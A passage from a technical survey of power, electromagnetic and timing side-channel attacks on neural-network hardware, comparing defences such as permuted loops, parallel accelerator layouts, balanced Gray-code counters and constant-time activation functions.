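The random offset makes each iteration equally likely to run in any of the 16 time slots, as in a full shuffle. But only 16 × 24⁴, or about 5.3 million, orders are possible, compared with 21 trillion for a full shuffle. An attacker who learns the offset knows each iteration's position to within four slots, however long the loop is.

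### Compiler support for permuted loops

Software controls the generator through an instruction-set extension. Before the loop starts, `pv.init` sets the number of iterations. Most of the other added instructions are versions of ordinary arithmetic instructions that also add the current permuted index to one operand. They use bits that are always zero in the standard instructions, so the core needs no new opcodes and ordinary programs still run.

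The loop body below adds up the products of two arrays, A and B. Here i is the normal index and j is the permuted one.

| Instruction | Ordinary code | PermuteV code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | load A[i] | calculate the address of A[j] |
| 2 | load B[i] | calculate the address of B[j] |
| 3 | multiply | load A[j] |
| 4 | add to the sum | load B[j] |
| 5 | move the pointer to the next item of A | multiply |
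| 6 | move the pointer to the next item of B | add to the sum |
| 7 | repeat unless finished | repeat unless finished, and get the next j |

Both versions have seven instructions. The ordinary loop moves two pointers forward, which works only if the items come in order. The permuted loop instead calculates each of the two addresses with a single instruction, `pv.add`, which multiplies the index by the size of an item and adds the result to the start address of the array. The branch at the end compares the number of completed iterations with N, because the highest index can come up at any point in the loop. The branch also advances the generator, which saves a separate instruction.

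Narkthong and Xu added a pass to LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, that rewrites loops in this way. The pass may transform a loop only if it meets three conditions:

- The number of iterations stays fixed while the loop runs, and the loop contains no `break` or `continue`.
- The compiler can express the index as a function of the iteration count, such as 3i + 1 or i² + 1. A branch inside the loop must not change the index depending on the data.
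- No iteration needs the result of another, except in an operation such as a sum, where the order does not affect the result.

The main loops of a neural network usually meet these conditions. Fully connected and convolutional layers compute sums, and ReLU processes each value separately. The core has room for three generators, so it can permute up to three nested loops, such as the loops over a layer's neurons and each neuron's weights.

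Because PermuteV relies on the compiler, it also cannot permute the loops of a neural network library bought as compiled code without the source. ShuffleV would reorder that library's instructions automatically. PermuteV also suits long loops better than short ones, so it would do less for AES software, which often loops over only 16 bytes.

### Time, area and energy

The LUT and flip-flop figures below are for complete test systems, which include memory and a few peripherals as well as the core. The unprotected system uses 6,547 LUTs and 5,890 flip-flops.

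| Design | Extra time on MAC code | Extra LUTs | Extra flip-flops | Needs recompiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Ibex, interval 16 | 37% | 2.40% | 1.21% | no |
| ShuffleV | 13.7% | 23.4% | 17.4% | no |
| ShuffleV with dummies, interval 16 | 41.8% | 23.0% | 19.0% | no |
| PermuteV, block size 4 | negligible | 4.12% | 1.36% | yes |
| PermuteV, block size 8 | negligible | 6.42% | 2.27% | yes |

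Moving the analysis into the compiler saves most of the added hardware. PermuteV with a block size of 4 adds 270 LUTs, while ShuffleV adds 1,532 for its buffer, dependency checks and register renaming. Both additions are larger as a share of the core alone, which has 3,161 LUTs. PermuteV adds about 9% to the core, and Narkthong and colleagues' figures for the bare cores imply that ShuffleV adds 40%. ShuffleV appears to use slightly fewer LUTs when dummy instructions are added, so differences of a few dozen LUTs mean little.

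ShuffleV has better evidence on running time. Narkthong and colleagues estimated that it needs 9% to 13% more cycles than Ibex on six standard image-recognition networks, from the smallest MobileNetV2 to ResNet50. These networks are impractical on such a small core. ResNet50 takes 23 billion cycles per image on Ibex, or nearly eight minutes at the test system's 50 MHz. Narkthong and Xu base their claim of negligible overhead on the unchanged instruction count and report no measured running times. The claim is plausible for a core as simple as Ibex, which ran at the same clock speed with and without the generator.

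Secure Ibex needs the least extra hardware but the most energy. One inference of the small test network took 3.24 millijoules on Ibex, 3.69 on ShuffleV, 3.96 on ShuffleV with dummy instructions and 4.68 on Secure Ibex, which is 44% more than on Ibex. ShuffleV's dummies use less energy because they do not include divisions. ShuffleV's running time also varies much less than Secure Ibex's, which matters for devices that must respond within a fixed time.

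### Electromagnetic attacks on ShuffleV

Narkthong and colleagues attacked ShuffleV while it ran the same five-weight program, using up to a million traces. They held a probe over the FPGA and added a signal that marked the start and end of each computation, so the traces were easier to align than they would be on a real product.

The attack on ShuffleV without dummies narrowed each of the first four weights to five candidates with equal correlation, after 45,000 to 130,000 traces, but failed to recover the fifth weight. Narkthong and colleagues count this as a 20% success rate, but it is closer to a break than a defence, because an attacker can test so few candidates by other means. They attribute the leak to the short distance between these four weights and the start signal. They conclude that ShuffleV protects every weight from the fifth onwards, but their only evidence for this is the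 fifth weight itself. With dummies added, the attack recovered none of the five weights.

When an attack of this kind fails, a stronger one may still succeed. Chen, Diavastos and colleagues showed this in *Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (2021) with PARADISE, a larger RISC-V core that randomly delays instructions whose results the program does not need immediately. They simulated power traces of AES and attacked them in three ways.

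| Attack | Traces for the unprotected core | Traces for PARADISE | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CPA | 1,800 | 470,000 | 261 times |
| CPA on sums of neighbouring time samples | 1,800 | 22,250 | 12 times |
| Profiled attack | 400 | 13,500 | 34 times |

Summing neighbouring samples, like summing the time slots of a shuffled neuron, takes hardly any extra work, but it removed most of the apparent protection. Chen and colleagues found that most evaluations of similar defences had used only the standard attack.

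The same method should work well against ShuffleV. In Narkthong and colleagues' simulations of a small network, shuffling moved MAC operations by at most 13 cycles in one direction and 19 in the other, so a window of 33 cycles would cover every position. By the rule for summed time slots, the attack would need about 33 times as many traces as on Ibex, or roughly 5,000 to 22,000 per weight. The estimate is rough because neighbouring MAC operations would fall inside the same window, but it is far below a million.

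### White-box and black-box attacks on PermuteV

Narkthong and Xu attacked loops of 16 to 64 MAC operations on PermuteV, again with a million traces. Their attack predicts the running sum at each step, assuming the loop runs in its normal order. In the white-box version, the attacker already knows all the weights before the one under attack. No real attacker would know these weights, but this version shows how much each step leaks. In the black-box version, the attacker starts with the first weight and must use each recovered weight to find the next.

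On the shortest loop, which has 16 iterations, the white-box attack recovered 10 of the 16 weights when the block size was 4, and 4 weights when it was 8. At both block sizes, the black-box attack recovered only the first weight, because it failed on the second and could not continue. The table gives the number of traces the white-box attack needed for some of the weights, which are numbered from 0.

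| Weight | Ibex | PermuteV, block size 4 | PermuteV, block size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 213 | 50,000 | 5,238 |
| 3 | 91 | 101,000 | not recovered |
| 7 | 224 | 121,000 | 54,000 |
| 11 | 282 | 203,000 | not recovered |
| 14 | 121 | 59,000 | 37,000 |
| 15 | 167 | 1,129 | 2,159 |

The last weight, at index 15, is easy to recover because the loop ends at the same moment and with the same total whatever order it runs in. An attacker who knows the other 15 weights can predict that total for each candidate value of the last one, so the attack works almost as well as it would without shuffling.

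The blocks probably explain much of the rest. The offset is 0 in one run out of 16. In those runs, with a block size of 4, the first four iterations are 0 to 3 in some order, so the running sum after them matches the attacker's prediction for weight 3. The same happens after 8 and 12 iterations, which exposes weights 7 and 11. With a block size of 8, only weight 7 is at the end of a block before the final one, and the attack recovered it but not weights 3 and 11. By the N² rule, a value that appears in one run out of 16 should need 256 times as many traces as on Ibex, or about 57,000 for weight 7. The measured counts are 121,000 and 54,000.

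The attack recovered far fewer weights as the number of loop iterations rose to 64, and from 48 iterations onwards the two block sizes protected equally well. Narkthong and Xu therefore recommend a block size of 4 for neural networks, whose loops usually have at least a few hundred iterations.

A black-box attacker could also exploit the final sum. Narkthong and Xu used random values for all the inputs, although their threat model lets the attacker choose them. If an attacker sets every input except one to zero, the final sum is the product of that input and its weight. That sum appears at the same moment in every run, and the attacker can predict it without knowing the other weights. A few thousand traces might then be enough for each weight in the first layer, however long the loop is. Deeper layers would be harder to attack this way because the attacker cannot set their inputs directly.

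The offset could be another weakness. The loop calculates two memory addresses in every iteration, and both depend on the offset, so a loop over 784 inputs gives an attacker 1,568 chances per trace to work out which of 784 starting points the core used. A profiled attack might recover the offset from a single trace, and the attacker would then know the position of each product to within four slots. Narkthong and Xu did not test either attack.

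### What the tests leave open

Nobody has published an attack on a whole network running on ShuffleV or PermuteV. Whole networks have longer loops, which favours PermuteV, but they also use each input once for every neuron, which gives the attacker more readings per trace. Neither design hides how many iterations a loop runs, so an attacker could probably still work out each layer's size.

The random number generation also needs more study. Narkthong and Xu started PermuteV's pseudo-random generator from a fixed seed in their tests to make the results reproducible, and they expect a better generator to give stronger protection. They describe the fixed seed as a lower bound on security, but their attack did not try to exploit it. With a fixed seed, the generator produces the same sequence every time the device starts. If an attacker reset the device before each inference, and the device always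 reached the loop after the same number of cycles, the loop would run in the same order every time and ordinary CPA would work again. A product would therefore need a fresh random seed at every start.

Narkthong and Xu also expect PermuteV to make timing and cache attacks harder, and plan to test this on desktop-class processors. The benefit is doubtful for attacks that measure total running time. If ReLU takes longer for positive sums than for negative ones, a loop over a whole layer takes the same total time in any order, and an attacker can still infer from that total how many sums were positive.

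## Accelerator layouts that leak less without masking

Ibex performs a layer's multiplications one at a time, whereas an accelerator performs many at once, so its power trace shows only their combined power consumption. How well this protects the weights depends on which values the multipliers share. The array's wiring and the software that maps a layer onto it together determine which values are shared.

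A convolutional layer applies several kernels to the same image, and each produces one output channel. In one step, an accelerator could multiply nine pixels by the nine weights of one kernel, one pixel by a weight from each kernel, or many pixels by the same weight.

| Multipliers share | Effect on an attacker who measures total power |
|---|---|
| neither inputs nor weights | the other multipliers act as noise |
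| the input | wrong guesses also match the trace |
| the weight | the attacker can predict every multiplier, and their signals add up |

Sharing a weight makes the attack easier, as Horvath and colleagues found in *Kraken* when they modelled 32 parallel threads together.

### Multipliers with different inputs

If each multiplier has its own input, the multipliers' activity is statistically independent. An attacker targeting one multiplier can average out the noise from the others with more traces, or remove it by setting their inputs to zero.

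Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, attacked compute-in-memory, a type of accelerator that multiplies inside the memory holding the weights. The chip they modelled adds up 256 products at once. They simulated a small version with 4-bit weights and switched on one input at a time, leaving the rest at zero, to sort the weights into five groups by Hamming weight (the number of ones in binary). To separate the weights within a group, they also switched on a weight they already knew. For example, 7, 11, 13 and 14 all contain three ones, but adding 1 gives 8, 12, 14 and 15, which contain one, two, three and four. The attack recovered every weight. The simulated traces had no noise, so a real chip would require repeated measurements.

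### Multipliers that share an input

In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) studied an array in which each unit computes a different neuron of the same layer. In each cycle, all units receive the same input, and each unit multiplies it by its own 8-bit weight and adds the product to its running sum.

Suppose the array has two units. The table counts the ones in their first products for two different sets of weights.

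| Input | Weights 3 and 10 | Weights 5 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| 85 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| 11 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 |

The totals are equal for every input, so an attacker could not tell the two sets apart at this step with any number of traces. Most such sets can be told apart from later running sums. But to use the total fully, an attacker would have to guess the weights of all the units together, and 15 units with 8-bit weights have 2¹²⁰ combinations for a single input. An attacker using CPA therefore models one unit and treats the rest as noise.

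Brosch and colleagues simulated this attack 10,000 times for each array size. In their model, a unit's power follows the Hamming weight of its first product and then the Hamming distance between successive sums, and nothing else on the chip draws power. The correct guess had the highest correlation in arrays of up to about 10 units when the attack targeted the first product, and up to about 15 when it targeted later sums. For the eighth sum, they fitted this formula to the correct guess's correlation with n units:

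ρ(n) = 0.482 · e^(−0.507n) + 0.393

The formula is inaccurate for very small arrays, giving a correlation of 0.68 for a single unit, where the simulated value is 1 by construction. For large arrays, it levels off at 0.39. With 30 independent units, the correlation would be only 1/√30, or 0.18, so the correct guess matches the trace better when the units share an input. The attack fails because wrong guesses match the trace just as well, and collecting more traces does not change that.

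They then built the array on an Artix-7 FPGA running at 1 MHz and recorded 100,000 traces for each array size. Even with one unit, the first product was unusable for the attack because loading the next input dominated the power consumption. Attacking the first two weights together recovered them from one unit after about 20,000 traces. With eight or more units, wrong guesses ranked above the correct one. Weights from a trained digit recogniser gave similar results.

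The limit of eight units may be due to the power model as much as the chip. With one unit, the correct pair of weights reached a correlation of 0.79 and the best wrong pair reached 0.77, whereas in simulation the values were 1 and about 0.2. At 100,000 traces, the random error in a correlation is only about 0.003, so more traces would have changed little. An attacker who first profiled the chip's real power behaviour might get past eight units.

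Brosch and colleagues conclude that CPA on total power is no longer a serious threat to arrays with 15 or more such units, and that masking is unnecessary against it. This assurance is weaker than a masking proof, which shows that the average power at any one moment is the same for every weight, so better guessing would not help a first-order attacker. The unmasked array's total power still depends on the weights, and the array is protected only because the known ways of searching for them fail.

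Their conclusion does not cover localised electromagnetic probes either, which pick up a small area of the chip. They estimate that, to succeed, a probe would need to isolate 15 or fewer units in theory, and four or fewer on their FPGA. Google's Edge TPU is also highly parallel, and electromagnetic probes can recover the architecture of the networks it runs. Shuffling the order of operations would help against a probe that isolates one unit, but operations that run at the same time cannot be reordered, so a more parallel array leaves less to shuffle.

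### Peeling away an array column by column

An earlier experiment shows how a stronger attacker can undo this protection. Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, attacked two small systolic arrays on an FPGA. In a single column of three multipliers, where each input serves only one multiplier, CPA recovered all three weights with 20,000 traces. In a 3 × 3 array, where each input passes from column to column, it recovered only the last column's weights, even with 460,000 traces. It failed on the other columns because one input affected two running sums in the same cycle. The activity of one such pair of sums had a correlation of 0.29. Noise-free simulated traces gave the same result, which rules out measurement noise as the cause.

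Li and colleagues then assumed an attacker with a second, identical device:

1. The attacker recovers the last column's weights by ordinary CPA. This column is the easiest, probably because inputs stop there.
2. They load those weights into the second device, set all its other weights to zero and record a trace for each input used on the target.
3. They subtract these traces from the target's, which removes the last column's activity, and attack the next column.
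4. They repeat the process for the first column.

This recovered all nine weights with 40,000 traces from the target, plus two profiling traces for each of them. The array that Brosch and colleagues tested has no last column to start from, since every unit receives the input at once. In an array of fewer than eight units, an attacker could start with whichever weight CPA finds, but in a larger array they would need another way to find the first weight.

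### Channel-level parallelism

Designers can choose the shared-input arrangement deliberately. *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization*, by Zhu, Lin and Zhou, rearranges convolutional layers for FPGAs in the cloud, where an attacker may rent part of the same chip. Instead of the usual layout, which parallelises the work within a kernel, it multiplies one input value at a time by weights from n channels in parallel. The multiplications themselves don't change, so the network needs no retraining and no random numbers.

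The attacks targeted the first convolutional layer of three networks on a PYNQ-Z2 board. The rank in the table is the average position of the correct weight among 256 guesses.

| Layout | Network | Weights recovered | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a kernel | all three | over 96% | below 1.5 |
| 6 channels | LeNet-5 | about 24% | above 45 |
| 8, 16 or 32 channels | VGG-16 and MobileNet | below 4.5% | 100 to 130 |

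Blind guessing would give a success rate of 0.4% and an average rank of about 128, so the attack on the two larger networks did little better than chance. LeNet-5's first layer has only six channels, which limits how many can share an input. Its weaker protection fits the limit of eight units that Brosch and colleagues measured.

Zhu and colleagues report that the layout can be optimised either for area, which cuts resource overhead by 83.64%, or for speed, which improves by 83.01%. They compare it with both the original layout and a masked design, but do not say which baseline each percentage uses, and they give no LUT or cycle counts. They also do not report the number of traces, so the success rates could rise if an attacker collected more.

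Approximate weights can be enough for an attacker, and they are easier to recover than exact ones. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on whole trained networks, with no noise and only one running sum leaking at a time. Even in these favorable conditions, exact recovery was hard and could take more than 150,000 traces for a simple network. One reason is that several candidate weights can produce the same sum after rounding, because 16-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart. Inputs to deeper layers also vary less, which makes CPA less effective.

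Building a copy that classified about as well as the original took far fewer traces, with 5,000 for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for VGG-11. For ResNet-18, 200,000 traces were not enough. At a realistic noise level, the first layer alone took more than ten million. Large networks on real chips may therefore be harder to copy than experiments on a few weights suggest, with or without a protective layout. But an attacker may still be able to build a useful copy if the layout only prevents exact recovery.

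### A counter that flips one bit per step

Balancing removes the differences in power use at their source. Researchers at TU Delft applied it to a compute-in-memory accelerator for binarized networks, in which the memory computes the XNOR of inputs and weights and a counter then adds up the ones. An ordinary counter changes only when it receives a 1, so its power use reveals each result. Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it Darker*, made two changes to it:

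- The counter uses a Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which neighbouring values differ in exactly one bit.
- It counts on every cycle. A 1 moves it up, while successive 0s move it alternately up and down, so they cancel in pairs. If the number of 0s is odd, the circuit subtracts one at the end.

Here are both counters for the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.

| Bit received | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
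|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bits flipped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced counter | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bits flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sequence has five 0s, so the final 4 becomes 3. The Hamming distance is now constant, but the Hamming weight still varies with the stored value. Mir and colleagues rely on the alternation to make that variation ambiguous, and also shuffle the results in groups of eight before the counter receives them.

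On an FPGA, CPA broke the original circuit after 4,500 traces but failed against the protected version with a million, and the protected version's t-scores stayed within ±4.5. In a separate measurement of the counters alone, balancing lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio from 6.6 to −1.8 decibels, a factor of about seven, but did not remove the leak.

Their theoretical case for the shuffling is too optimistic, for much the same reason as the estimate for BlackJack. It relies on the low chance, about 4 in 10¹⁵, that the whole order repeats, but CPA does not need the order to repeat. After each group of eight results, the counter's value also does not depend on their order, so an attack aimed at those moments would only have to overcome the balanced counter. The CPA in the tests did not target those moments, because it predicted the count over four results at a time.

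For comparison, Mir and colleagues added BoMaNet's masking to the same circuit.

| Increase over the unprotected circuit | Balancing and shuffling | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| LUTs | 33.6% | 247% |
| Flip-flops | 100% | 657% |
| Power on the FPGA | 36.8% | 472% |
| Area in a 40-nanometre design | 37% | 470% |
| Power in a 40-nanometre design | 51.2% | 683% |
| Cycles | 0% | 3% |

The unprotected circuit has only 193 LUTs and 26 flip-flops, so these percentages would be much smaller for a complete accelerator. The 40-nanometre figures come from a chip design that nobody has manufactured. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 0.48%, a loss that a Gray code decoder would prevent.

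### Comparison with dual-rail logic

Dual-rail logic, which MaskedNet used for its sign bit, pairs every signal with its opposite instead of balancing one counter. *Formally Proved Security of Assembly Code Against Power Analysis* (2015) applies the idea to software on an 8-bit microcontroller and formally proves that the code is balanced. Such a proof assumes that both bits of a pair leak equally, instead of relying on random numbers as a masking proof does.

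MaskedNet's sign bit still leaked, and *Scaling Trends for Dual-Rail Logic Styles against Side-Channel Attacks* (Nawaz, Kamel and colleagues) notes that dual-rail circuits in general weaken the signal without fully preventing attacks. On FPGAs, where designers have little control over the wiring, *Your Rails Cannot Hide From Localized EM* (Immler, Specht and Unterstein, 2017) found that dual-rail logic improves security against power measurements but not against a high-resolution electromagnetic probe. *Dual-Rail Precharge Logic-Based Side-Channel Countermeasure for DNN Systolic Array* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has since applied dual-rail logic to a neural network accelerator.

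The Gray-code counter has a similar weakness. From 1, counting up to 2 flips the second bit, while counting down to 0 flips the first. If the flip-flops holding these bits draw slightly different power, or an attacker can tell them apart with a probe, the direction of the count leaks.

*Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators* (2026), from the Delft group, compares several counters. Equalising both Hamming weight and Hamming distance, combined with duplicated circuitry to even out the power, performed better than traditional dual-rail designs. For compute-in-memory more generally, *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) offers a balanced design, which has less area and delay, and a glitch-aware design, which better resists advanced attacks.

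Balancing can take less extra power if only one part of the chip leaks. Sapui and Tahoori (2024), in *Power Side-Channel Analysis and Mitigation for Neural Network Accelerators*, simulated an analogue compute-in-memory design, which adds up products as electric currents. The memory array showed no leakage in a million traces, but the converters that turn its currents into digital numbers leaked after about 7,000. Sapui and Tahoori duplicated only the comparators in those converters and swapped the inputs of each copy, so that one charges when the other discharges. The simulated design then passed CPA and TVLA at a million traces and used 50.25% more power, compared with 100% more for duplicating everything. On a manufactured chip, the paired comparators would differ slightly, as the two wires of a dual-rail circuit do.

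## Making execution time independent of the data

The sweep that recovers weights from the timing of ReLU needs no power probe, and masking, shuffling or balancing the multiplications does not stop it. Constant-time code stops it without random numbers or new hardware. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues, 2026) describes constant-time versions of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, and two smooth relatives of ReLU, GELU and Swish, for an Arm Cortex-M4.

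One goal was for each function to take the same time for every input, which hides the sums and so protects the weights. A second goal was for all the functions to take the same time as each other, which hides the type of function the network uses. The second goal protects only the architecture, which most of the masked designs treat as public.

### Selecting a value without a branch

An ordinary ReLU implementation may compile to a branch, which sends the processor to one of two instruction sequences that can differ in length. Even if the lengths match, taking the branch can add cycles because the processor fetches the next instructions from another place in flash memory.

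The constant-time version uses a bit mask, a number whose bits are all 1 or all 0. (This is unrelated to the random numbers used in masking.) Maji and colleagues build the mask for an 8-bit sum from the sum's sign bit.

| Step | Sum of 37 | Sum of −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the sum in binary | 00100101 | 11111011 |
| Copy the sign bit to every position | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| Invert every bit | 11111111 | 00000000 |
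| AND the result with the sum | 00100101, or 37 | 00000000, or 0 |

A program can run the same instructions whichever of two values, a or b, it selects by computing (a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m), where the mask m is all ones to select a and all zeros to select b. Tyvodar and colleagues apply this to 32-bit floating-point numbers by treating them as bit strings. The same selection would make max pooling and argmax constant-time, since both repeatedly keep the larger of two values.

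### One formula for four functions

Sigmoid and tanh are harder because they involve exponentials, and the time that standard library functions take to compute them varies with the input. Tyvodar and colleagues replaced these functions with a Padé approximation, a ratio of two polynomials that closely follows a function near zero:

tanh(x) ≈ x · (1 + 5x²/39 + 2x⁴/715 + x⁶/135135) / (1 + 6x²/13 + 10x⁴/429 + 4x⁶/19305)

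For x = 1, the numerator is 1.131010 and the denominator is 1.485056. Their ratio is 0.761594, which matches tanh(1) to six decimal places. The computation uses the same additions, multiplications and single division for every input.

The formula fails for large inputs because it keeps growing while the true function levels off at 1. At x = 500, it would give about 18. The program therefore replaces the result with 1 or −1 beyond a threshold, a step called saturation. Tyvodar and colleagues put the threshold where the formula's error equals the error of rounding up to 1. This happens at about x = 4.97, where the formula reaches 1 and both errors are about 0.0001. The program always computes the formula and then selects the final value with a bit mask, so saturated inputs take no less time than others.

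The other three functions reuse the same approximation.

| Function | Expressed through tanh | Threshold | Value beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | ½(1 + tanh(x/2)) | 9.94 | 0 or 1 |
| Swish | x · sigmoid(x) | 8 | 0 or x |
| GELU | about (x/2)(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))) | 3.6 | 0 or x |

ReLU needs no formula, so it would finish much sooner than the other activation functions. To match their timing, the program also runs dummy arithmetic based on the tanh formula, which does not affect the result, and a few instructions that do nothing. Using only empty instructions would have been simpler, but a long run of them could stand out in a power trace.

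### Speed and accuracy on a Cortex-M4

Tyvodar and colleagues timed three functions on inputs from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.01, and all five on inputs from −500 to 500 in steps of 1. They ran each input five times. Every run took 88 cycles in the first test and 108 in the second. The table compares these results with the times of the unprotected functions, which are approximate or average values.

| Function | Unprotected, −8 to 8 | Protected | Unprotected, −500 to 500 | Protected |
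|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12 | 88 | 9 | 108 |
| Sigmoid | 221 | 88 | 161 | 108 |
| tanh | 403 | 88 | 157 | 108 |
| GELU | not tested | not tested | 103 | 108 |
| Swish | not tested | not tested | 174 | 108 |

Protection made tanh 4.6 times as fast in the first test but about 1.5 times as fast in the second. The wider input range cannot fully explain the gap, because even the slowest unprotected tanh in the second test took only 225 cycles. The two baselines probably differed in code or compiler settings, so the size of the speedup is uncertain. GELU became slightly slower on average, but its unprotected version sometimes took 503 cycles, which matters for a device that must meet a deadline.

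ReLU became 12 times slower in the five-function version. The unprotected ReLU already took 9 cycles for every input, so the 99 added cycles only hide which function the network uses, and a network with a public architecture does not need them. If each product takes seven cycles, as in the BlackJack experiments, they would add about 2% to the time for a neuron with 784 inputs but would nearly double the time for a neuron with 15 inputs.

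The largest errors were 0.0000075 for sigmoid and 0.000096 for tanh in the first test, and 0.0004 for GELU and 0.0011 for Swish in the second. The second test's steps of 1 missed the worst point for Swish, just above x = 8, where the program returns x itself, which is about 0.0027 too high. This error is only 0.03% of the value and probably harmless, although Tyvodar and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of a whole network.

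The steps are also so coarse that only nine of the second timing test's 1,001 inputs fall inside the threshold for tanh, where testing matters most. A leak there is unlikely because the instructions are the same for all inputs, but the test would not rule out a leak that depends on particular operands.

### Why random delays failed

An earlier defence, described in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023), added random delays to the activation functions instead of making their timing constant. It drew each delay from a normal distribution wide enough to cover the gap between the fastest and slowest functions. On a Cortex-M4, individual times then ranged from about 3 to 10 milliseconds for all three functions, and a plot showed no visible pattern.

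| Function | Mean time without delays | Mean time with delays |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 ms | 6.31 ms |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 ms | 6.72 ms |
| tanh | 0.52 ms | 6.81 ms |

Adding a random delay spreads out the timings, but the functions' mean times still differ by nearly the same amounts as before, because the delay adds the same time on average to every function. The delayed functions passed a t-test comparing 5,000 timings for a fixed input with 5,000 for random inputs. But the test compared timings only within the same function, so it could not show whether an attacker can tell the functions apart.

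Tyvodar and colleagues showed that an attacker can. They built their own version of the defence, with delays of microseconds to suit their faster code, and attacked it with templates, which are statistical profiles of each candidate:

1. The attacker times 10,000 runs of each function on random inputs and records the mean μ and variance σ². The means were 9.96 microseconds for ReLU, 12.38 for sigmoid and 14.52 for tanh, each with a standard deviation of about 4.5.
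2. The attacker times the unknown function on many random inputs.
3. For each candidate, the attacker adds up −ln σ² − (t − μ)²/σ² over all measured times t, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

The correct function became distinguishable from the others after about 2,000 measurements in all three cases, but fewer may be enough. The average of 100 measurements has a standard error of 0.45 microseconds, and the two closest means are 2.14 microseconds apart, so an attacker who picked the nearest mean would be right about 99% of the time.

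Longer random delays would only raise the number of measurements an attacker needs. Doubling the spread of the delays would quadruple that number and slow the program further. Breier and colleagues report an overhead of 3% to 11% for a neuron with 4,096 inputs, whose arithmetic takes 90 milliseconds on their board. At the same speed, a neuron with 784 inputs takes 18 milliseconds, so an average delay of 6 milliseconds would add about a third to its execution time. The random dummy instructions in Secure Ibex also leave differences in average time.

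### Compilers can put the branch back

Tyvodar and colleagues wrote the unprotected ReLU as an ordinary conditional expression. It took constant time because the compiler translated the expression into a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds and needs no branch. When they wrote the saturation step in the same style, its timing varied, so they used explicit bit masks there and inspected the resulting machine code.

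The masks survived all three optimisation levels the researchers tested, but unoptimised debug builds were unsuitable. The researchers also warn that link-time optimisation, which rewrites a whole program at once, could restore the branches. Whether a network's source code leaks can therefore depend on how it is compiled.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often this happens by compiling eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures with many versions of GCC and LLVM. In 44,604 experiments, they compared runs with different keys and looked for branches or memory accesses that depended on the key. They found some on every architecture, with every compiler and at every optimisation level, even in a library whose source code its developers had formally verified. The compilers detect certain arithmetic patterns that select one of two values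 and replace them with a branch, which is often faster. The bit-mask selection in an activation function has the same form, so it faces the same risk.

One remedy is a selection function that the compiler must translate without branches at every optimisation level. *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a new function of this kind, `__builtin_ct_select`. For 32-bit Arm chips of the Cortex-M4's generation, the compiler turns it into the same kind of bit-mask arithmetic that Tyvodar and colleagues wrote by hand. Trail of Bits reports that the selections stayed constant-time in all initial tests. Alexandre was still revising the patches in May 2026 (*Native ct.select support for ARM64*, 2026). Developers who use GCC, as Tyvodar and colleagues did, would have to switch compilers or keep checking their builds.

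*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) automates part of that check. The tool runs a compiled program with different secrets and counts the instructions executed in each of 13 classes, such as integer loads and branches. Any difference in the counts signals a leak. For a password check that stops at the first wrong character, the tool counted 242 loads for the right password and 153 for a wrong one. For a version that checks every character, it counted 259 both times. The tool classified all 22 benchmark programs correctly, but most were cryptographic routines and none was a neural network.

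The tool would miss a ReLU whose two branches contain the same number of instructions of each class, even if taking the branch adds a cycle. It also assumes that an instruction takes the same time regardless of its operands, and does not model caches. Its tracing engine, Valgrind, runs programs under an operating system, so firmware for a bare microcontroller would need a different engine. The processor's own cycle counter, which Tyvodar and colleagues used, captures all these effects, but only for the inputs a developer tries.

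### Instructions that take varying amounts of time

Even when a program runs the same instructions every time, its execution time can depend on the data if an instruction takes longer for some operands. Floating-point arithmetic is the main concern in neural networks. The Cortex-M4 in these tests has a floating-point unit, but a Cortex-M0+ does not. On the M0+, each multiplication in the Padé formula would call a software routine whose time depends on the operands, so the protection would be lost.

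Maji and colleagues solved this by converting the weights to fixed point. They scaled all the weights in a layer to the largest exponent, so that 1.75, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 2⁻² became 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25, and stored each in three bytes instead of four. Very small weights lost some precision. The table shows the number of cycles for 25 MAC operations.

| Processor | Floating point | Constant-time fixed point |
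|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P | 6,828 | 8,541 |
| Cortex-M0+ | 8,406 | 2,258 |
| RISC-V chip | 7,530 | 209 |

On the two 32-bit processors, constant-time arithmetic was several times faster than the code it replaced. It was slower only on the 8-bit ATmega, where multiplications took twice as long but simpler additions offset much of the increase.

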